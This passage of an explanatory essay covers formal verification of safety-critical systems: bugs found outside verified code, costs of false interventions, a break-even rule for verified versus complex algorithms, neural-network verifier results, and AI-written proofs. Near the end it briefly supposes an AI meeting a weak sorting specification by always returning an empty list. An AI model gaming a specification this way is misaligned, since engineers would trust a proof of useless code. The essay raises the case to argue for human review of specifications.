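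| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi discarded its old saved state before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's proof still passed after the researchers disabled its protection against carrying out a request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success when the prover had crashed, even for programs that asserted something false |

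Many of these bugs occurred because the proofs, though valid, depended on easily overlooked assumptions that did not hold. Verdi's connecting code relied on one network read returning a client's whole request, so the server crashed when a read returned only part of it. Chapar's algorithms required a reliable network, but its code used a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages.

Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in the verified protocols themselves during more than eight months of work and found none. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and users of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems are much larger and have many more users. In the mailing-list post *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that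 a fair comparison would give the same resources to other ways of improving reliability. He is right that the study cannot show whether proof was the best use of the effort.

The verified parts are still likely to have fewer bugs. Verified code can violate a proved property only if a programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verification tool, hides it, whereas a single mistake is enough in unverified code.

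More recent cases follow a similar pattern. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a file-compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct in Lean, a proof assistant. In about 106 million test runs, an AI agent found no memory errors in the program's own code, but it found one in the runtime software that every Lean program relies on. It also crashed the program through a file reader that nobody had verified.

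Verified cryptographic libraries can still contain bugs, including in their specifications and proofs. Bhargavan (2026) writes in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that most of the bugs users found in the HACL* library were in its 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code, though his team twice found errors in the specifications during nine years of use. He reported no bugs so far in the verified code of libcrux, a newer library that his company maintains. Kobeissi (2026) later described 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library in *Verification Theatre*. He places nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs, including a wrong constant. Both writers have a stake in the dispute, but they agree that most of the bugs were outside the verified code.

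Fonseca and colleagues found no faults in the part of a verifier that does the reasoning. That now looks less reassuring, because Lean (2026) released two updates within a week in July to fix errors in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. Either error could make the kernel accept a false theorem. However, both updates describe deliberate attacks with malicious code, which are a smaller worry for a team checking its own braking software.

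Even an unfinished proof can also help engineers. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports that developers first noticed many bugs while writing the specification and comparing it with the code, despite extensive earlier testing. Some errors were only in the specification and others only in the code, so checking either one alone would have missed some.

None of these programs controls a machine, so the bug counts don't predict how often a verified car will fail, but they do suggest where its engineers should look for bugs. In a car, the connecting code reads the range sensor, converts its units and sends commands to the brakes. Such code is usually short enough to test intensively. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit to test such connections and assumptions, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs. A team that has proved its controller correct should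 therefore concentrate its testing on the connecting code rather than test less.

### Harm from unneeded interventions

A safety mechanism can cause an accident by acting when nothing is wrong. MCAS is an extreme example, because neither of the two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft that crashed was about to stall when MCAS first pushed the nose down.

False warnings usually do less damage. A stick shaker vibrates the pilot's control column to warn of a stall. According to Boeing records that KNKT cites, it activated on 27 Boeing 737 flights during or shortly after take-off between 2001 and 2018. Eighteen crews returned, three diverted, five continued to their destination, and the outcome of one flight is unknown. On Lion Air Flight 610, however, the stick shaker and other warnings added to the crew's workload while they tried to work out why the aircraft kept descending.

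People also stop responding to alarms that are usually false, a problem known as alarm fatigue. In *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, reported 98 alarm-related incidents between January 2009 and June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. It cited estimates that 85% to 99% of alarm signals require no action by staff. Some of the incidents involved alarms that were inaudible or wrongly set, so the figures do not show how many patients died because staff had stopped paying attention.

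A proof that a car will never hit an obstacle does not rule out a rear-end crash when the car brakes by itself for an obstacle that isn't there. Neither its driver nor the driver behind can ignore the braking. Suppose two cars travel at 30 metres per second, 45 metres apart, and the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the rear car will hit the stopped front car at 15 metres per second.

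Needless interventions are usually much more common than missed obstacles, so designers can measure their risk more easily. If a car brakes needlessly once in 1,000 hours, a small test fleet will record dozens of cases within months. Engineers can then adjust the thresholds, brake more gently when there is room, or give the monitor a better sensor.

### A break-even rule

We can compare a verified algorithm with a more capable one by estimating how often each causes an accident. Let c be the share of operating time in which the simple algorithm's guarantee holds, and q its accident rate per hour in the remaining time. Let p be the accident rate of the complex algorithm over all conditions. The simple algorithm is safer only if

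(1 − c)q < p

Suppose a simple algorithm's guarantee holds 99.9% of the time, and that the algorithm causes no accidents when it holds and one every 100 hours when it doesn't. Suppose a complex algorithm causes one accident every million hours. The simple algorithm then averages (1 − 0.999) × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour, ten times the complex one's rate.

Rearranging the rule gives the coverage the simple algorithm needs, c > 1 − p/q. With q still at 0.01:

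| Accident rate of the complex algorithm, p | Coverage the simple algorithm must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 hours | 99.99% |

The better the complex algorithm is, the harder it is for a simple algorithm with a partial guarantee to beat it. Designers can also lower q by having the vehicle detect when it is leaving its operating envelope and stop somewhere safe. In the example, this might reduce q from 0.01 to 0.0001, which would make the simple algorithm ten times safer than the complex one.

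If needless interventions happen f times an hour and each causes an accident with probability h, the left side becomes (1 − c)q + fh. With one needless stop in 1,000 hours and one accident in 10,000 such stops, fh is 10⁻⁷, which hardly matters here. With one accident in 100 stops, fh is 10⁻⁵, and no improvement in coverage could make the simple algorithm safer.

A person may have to drive wherever a verified car's guarantee doesn't apply. Waymo's cars had about 180 crashes with injuries over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,020. If a verified car had half Waymo's crash rate but could cover only half that distance, and its passengers had to drive the rest themselves, there would be about 45 + 510 = 555 such crashes, about three times as many as with Waymo alone. The verified car would have to cover more than 90% of the distance to bring the total below Waymo's. This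 assumes that crash rates are the same on every road, which they are not, but it shows how a safer car can lead to more injuries if people have to drive themselves often enough.

Designers can sometimes combine the two algorithms, using the verified one wherever its guarantee holds and the complex one elsewhere. If the complex algorithm's accidents are spread evenly over time, the combined rate in the first example is 0.001 × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. If they all happen in conditions outside the guarantee, such as fog, the rate is still 10⁻⁶. The combination is therefore never worse than the complex algorithm alone, provided the system always recognises which conditions it is in and switches algorithms safely.

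### Why p is the number engineers know least well

Engineers can estimate c by recording how often vehicles leave the operating envelope, and measure q by staging the conditions outside it. By the rule of three, about 300 hours without an accident would show that q is below 0.01, but showing that p is below one in a million would take about 3 million hours.

Suppose the complex algorithm has driven for 30,000 hours without an accident. Its true rate may be one accident per million hours, but the test shows only that the rate is below about one per 10,000 hours, which is ten times the simple algorithm's rate of one per 100,000. A designer who goes by the best guess would pick the complex algorithm. Because a developer's best guess is easy to make too optimistic, safety assessors usually have to go by the upper bound, which favors the simple algorithm.

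Leveson distrusts such estimates altogether. She writes in Communications of the ACM that virtually every accident she examined involved a system whose probabilistic risk assessment had shown that the accident could not or would not happen. Her warning also applies to c. If engineers believe that their assumptions hold 99.999% of the time and the true figure is 99.9%, they will calculate an accident rate of 10⁻⁷ when the real one is 10⁻⁵, and choose the wrong algorithm. But assumptions that fail in one hour out of 1,000 should show up early in service if somebody is checking them, though a failure that happens once in a million hours probably won't.

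### When the simple model is just as accurate

The break-even rule matters only if the complex algorithm performs better. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that simple models often perform about as well as neural networks and other complex models on structured data with meaningful features, such as age or blood pressure.

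Her best-known example is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. Some US courts use COMPAS, a commercial program whose formula is secret. Rudin and her colleagues used an algorithm to find a short list of rules in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. This list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

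She also gives a general reason to expect such results. If many different models fit a data set about equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple enough to understand. Designers should look for a simple model before assuming that it would be less accurate. This advice suits many safety functions, whose inputs are often speeds, distances, pressures and temperatures.

The example is less convincing as evidence about very low failure rates. Both the rules and COMPAS are wrong about a third of the time, probably because the available facts don't determine who will be arrested again. Two models can easily tie on a problem like that. A braking system that is 99.9% accurate makes ten times as many errors as one that is 99.99% accurate, but many comparisons would treat the two as tied because their accuracy differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

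The claim is also harder to apply to images and language, where a single pixel or word means little without its context. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that explain a decision by showing similar parts of training images, such as another bird's head. These classifiers were nearly as accurate as ordinary networks at identifying bird species. But they still use a neural network to measure similarity, so even someone who can follow the explanation can't prove that the classifier will recognise every bird, or that a similar one would recognise every pedestrian.

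## How complex an algorithm can be and still be verified

Engineers can now prove narrow claims about neural networks with millions of parameters, though nobody can prove that an image classifier will recognise every bird. What a designer has to give up for verifiability depends on which claims they can prove and how long each proof takes. For some networks, proofs have become much faster. When researchers first checked the small networks that imitate the ACAS Xu table, single checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools completed all 186 checks on these networks, with a limit of about two minutes per check.

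### Bounding each layer, then splitting cases

A verifier starts with the set of permitted inputs and calculates a range of possible values for each unit in the neural network's first layer, then for each unit in the next, until it has a range for the output. If every value in the output range satisfies the property, the proof is complete and covers infinitely many inputs at once. But the calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, and the excess tends to grow from layer to layer.

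Simple interval arithmetic can give a wider range than a formula can actually produce. For example, y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where ReLU(x) is the larger of 0 and x, is always 0. If x is between 0 and 1, each term is also between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic puts y between −1 and 1. It treats the two terms as unrelated, which allows for the impossible case where the first is 1 and the second is 0.

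Better tools keep a formula for each unit instead of two numbers. Since x is never negative here, both units are always on and both terms equal x, so y = x − x = 0.

If x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, each unit may be on or off, and no single straight line describes it. The tool then encloses the unit between two lines:

λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2

The slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. With λ = 0, the tool can prove only that y ≤ 1. With λ = 1/2, it can prove that y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, automatically tightens its bounds as far as it can.

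Suppose the property is y ≤ 0.4. This is true, but an upper bound of 1/2 on y does not prove it, so the tool splits the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, both units are on and y = x − x = 0. If x is negative, both are off and y = 0 − 0 = 0. Since y is 0 in both cases, this proves the property.

The general method is called branch and bound:

1. Calculate bounds on the output for the whole set of inputs.
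2. If the bounds prove the property, stop. If a search finds an input that violates it, report the counterexample.
3. Otherwise, pick a unit that could be on or off, treat the two possibilities as separate cases, and repeat for each.

Once the verification tool has fixed every unit as on or off, the network is a linear formula and is easy to check. In the worst case, an exact answer requires checking every on/off pattern separately, and each undecided unit doubles the number of patterns. A unit that stays on for all permitted inputs doesn't add to this number, so a network is much easier to verify over a small set of inputs than over a large one. When the network has only a few input variables, tools can split the ranges of those variables instead of splitting units into on and off cases.

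### What NP-completeness does and does not imply

Katz and colleagues proved in the Reluplex paper that deciding whether a ReLU neural network has a counterexample to a given property is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, but every known method that is guaranteed to find one or rule one out takes time that, for some networks, grows faster than any polynomial in the network's size.

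The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logic puzzle. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or c" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Another formula, x − ReLU(2x − 1), is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so it can exclude the values in between. An input that satisfies all these formulas solves the puzzle. A fast method for every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

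A particular braking network may still be easy to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes 100 test networks that encode random puzzles with up to 100 variables, and reports that three tools solved all of them.

Verifying programs in general is harder in the worst case than verifying neural networks, because no method can decide every question about every program. Engineers still verify many programs by writing them in a form that suits a proof. The worst-case difficulty of verifying neural networks therefore doesn't mean that they are harder to verify than ordinary programs.

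The result means engineers cannot count on a tool to verify every network of a given size. They also cannot be sure beforehand how long a check will take, and retraining may turn an easy check into a hard one.

### What the tools could prove in 2025 and 2026

In the 2026 competition, each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. However, 1,080 of the problems involved sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. It solved 91% of the rest.

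The table shows its results on some of the tasks. A question counts as solved if the tool found a proof or a counterexample.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Solved | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn advice for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 2026 |
| Indoor objects, with a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 99 of 100 | 2026 |
| Small photos of 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 2026 |
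| Photos, with small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 | 2025 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 43 of 45 | 2025 |
| Large photos, with the VGG16 network | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 2025 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is about 1,800 times the size of the vision transformers, yet the tool solved all the VGG16 questions and only 63% of the transformer questions. Some of the VGG16 questions allowed just one pixel to change, which leaves few units undecided. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

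Nearly all the image properties were forms of local robustness, and the permitted changes were tiny. In the indoor task, the camera moved by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 20 metres per second travels in half a microsecond. A proof for such a small movement gives almost no assurance about what the network will do a tenth of a second later.

The transformers and the object detector in the competition were also far smaller than those in use. The transformers had two or three layers and classified only about 60% of unaltered photos correctly, with ten kinds of object to choose between. The base version of the standard vision transformer has 12 layers and about 86 million parameters, more than 1,000 times as many as these had. For the detection task, the team behind α,β-CROWN used a version of the object detector YOLOv2 with its main part replaced by a much smaller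 network. This detector took images of 52 by 52 pixels, while a full-HD colour frame contains over 700 times as many numbers. α,β-CROWN solved 61 of the 72 questions in this task.

Progress is nevertheless fast. On the two networks that classify images into 100 kinds of object, α,β-CROWN solved 64.5% of the questions in 2025 and 80% in 2026, although the images may have differed between the two years.

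A verifier can also be useful when it refutes a property. The best traffic-sign network was right on 96% of German test images, but the verifier found counterexamples for all 43 questions it solved about the sign networks. Test accuracy did not show how easily small pixel changes could alter the networks' answers.

### What certified training costs in accuracy

Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, much as programmers can write code to be easier to prove correct. Certified training penalises weights that give loose bounds as well as weights that give wrong answers. The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) defines as the share of validation images for which a verifier proves robustness.

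Ladner and colleagues report results for six classifiers with state-of-the-art certified training. CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of object and TinyImageNet has 200. A change of 2/255 means each colour value in the image can rise or fall by two steps on a scale of 255.

| Images and permitted change | Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | No answer in 1,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
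| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Good networks without certified training classify more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training therefore lowers ordinary accuracy by more than 9 percentage points at 2/255 and more than 37 at 8/255, even for the wide networks, which were more accurate. Protection against slightly altered images would not justify this loss in a pedestrian detector, because the detector would make many more mistakes on ordinary images.

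At 2/255, the wide network was more accurate than the normal one, but the verifier could prove less about it. Part of that gap comes from the time limit, because questions the verifier doesn't answer in time count as failures. The wide network's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. Across all six networks, the unanswered questions took about 35 days of computing time.

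### Checking a neural certificate during operation

Earlier proofs about machines relied on a function that engineers found by hand or by optimisation, such as the Lyapunov function V for lane keeping or the barrier function h for the car and the wall. A neural certificate is a network that learns such a function. This helps when nobody can find a formula for a machine, but the learned function cannot be used in a proof until someone verifies that it meets the required conditions. A barrier function must be non-negative in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and it must not fall too fast near its boundary.

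Checking them everywhere is expensive. If a simple method tests 100 values of each variable, a machine with six variables needs 100⁶, or a trillion, test points. One path through the same space needs only about 100. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore verify the certificate only where the machine could soon be. Their monitor repeats these steps:

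1. Observe the machine's state.
2. Calculate a set that contains every state it could reach within the lookahead time, using only the limits on its commands.
3. If the set contains no unsafe state, let the controller continue.
4. Otherwise, find the certificate's boundary between the present state and the unsafe one, and check the conditions there for each on/off pattern inside the set.
5. If a check fails, switch to a fail-safe controller.

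The test used a simulated satellite that approaches another one and issues a new command every 0.1 seconds. The complete offline proof took 50 seconds for a certificate with two layers of eight units, and 253 seconds with four layers. With eight layers of 16 units, it had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead.

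It also found faults in the certificate that the offline tool could not settle. It raised a warning in 5 of 323 runs with a lookahead of 4 seconds, and in 164 runs with a lookahead of 20 seconds. A designer who wants early warnings from this certificate would have to accept the fail-safe controller taking over in about half of all runs.

The monitor's guarantee holds only if every check finishes before the next observation, but the reported times are averages. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that checks near the boundary may take longer and that the fail-safe controller may not always react in time. The method also needs a correct model of the machine's motion. Most importantly, it needs a fail-safe controller that works when the certificate has just turned out to be wrong. The method can replace the complete proof of a certificate, but engineers still have to verify that controller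 some other way.

### Machine-written software and machine-written proofs

AI systems can now write verification tools. Two people used Anthropic's Claude Code to write Vibecheck in two months, and it came second of 13 tools in the 2026 competition. It solved 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, with no recorded errors. One of its two developers, Stanley Bak, also helped to organise the competition, but the organisers ran all the tools on equally priced hardware and published the results.

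Nobody has proved Vibecheck correct. This matters little for its 1,161 counterexamples, because anyone can run the network on the input and see whether it violates the property. A late bug in another tool, Agate, produced invalid counterexamples, which the organisers' checks rejected. But Vibecheck's results for the 1,947 properties it reported as proved depend on its code being correct.

Established tools make such errors too. Kaulen and colleagues describe a test of 50 false properties whose counterexamples were hard to find. One tool reported proofs of 12 of them and another reported 18. The organisers' long-term goal is to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

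Proof assistants already work this way for ordinary software. They check every step of a proof, so an AI can make thousands of failed attempts without doing harm, and it does not matter who or what wrote the proof that passes. The remaining bugs are then likely to be in the specification or in unverified code around the proved part, as the AI-written compression program showed.

People still have to check the specification and the assumptions. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, an AI could meet it with a program that always returns an empty list. If the assumptions contradict each other, the AI can prove anything from them.

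Zheng and colleagues would let AI models draft specifications but not approve them. They want independent checks that a draft is well formed, that its conditions can all hold at once, that each part traces back to a system requirement, and that it fits the system's observed behaviour. The second check would catch contradictory assumptions, and the third might catch the empty list. None of these checks can show that the requirement itself prevents the hazard, so an engineer who understands the hazard has to judge whether it does. As proofs become easier to produce, this review is likely to take up a larger share of the human effort.

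### Can cheaper proofs make the fallback more capable?

A fallback that steers a car to the hard shoulder would be safer than one that stops it in a motorway lane, but its proof also has to cover steering, lane position and gaps in the traffic. Automated proof writing can reduce the work of proving the program's logic correct, but it helps engineers less with calculating the recoverable region.

Neural-network verifiers can check some neural controllers and control certificates. One set of problems in the 2026 competition involved certificates for control tasks with two to six variables, where the property had to hold in every permitted state, not just near a few examples. Three tools solved all 12 problems, proving the property in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. Another set involved a neural controller that stabilises a drone moving in two dimensions. Two tools solved all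 80 problems and proved 68 of the properties. However, the model of the drone's motion was a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

A verified fallback can now be a small neural network instead of a hand-written formula, provided the network has few inputs and each has a clear physical meaning. Designers will probably be able to verify a fallback that steers the car long before they can verify a network that does all the driving. But a fallback that steers also has to know where the lane and the other cars are, and if it gets this information from a camera network, its proof depends on that network being accurate.

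### What faster provers cannot supply

Many perception tasks have no complete specification to verify an algorithm against. Even an infinitely fast verifier would need someone to define which images contain a pedestrian. Zheng and colleagues accept that the behaviour of learning-enabled systems "cannot be completely specified or analysed at the model level".

One task in the competition avoids the problem by using a second network. This network generates a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the network under test estimates the distance from the image. The property to verify is that the estimate is close to the chosen distance. The generator needs only five input numbers, so the best tools solved 20 of 21 questions, even though the networks had up to 68 million parameters. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

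Zheng and colleagues instead recommend specifying what the perception network must send to the rest of the system. Along with a label such as "pedestrian", it should send its evidence, its uncertainty, where and when the label applies, and the conditions in which the network is expected to be reliable. When those conditions fail, it should output "unknown". Engineers can then try to prove that the planner responds safely to every possible output, including "unknown". They still need testing, or a simpler sensor that can detect the obstacle independently, to check whether the network is right when it confidently classifies a road as empty.
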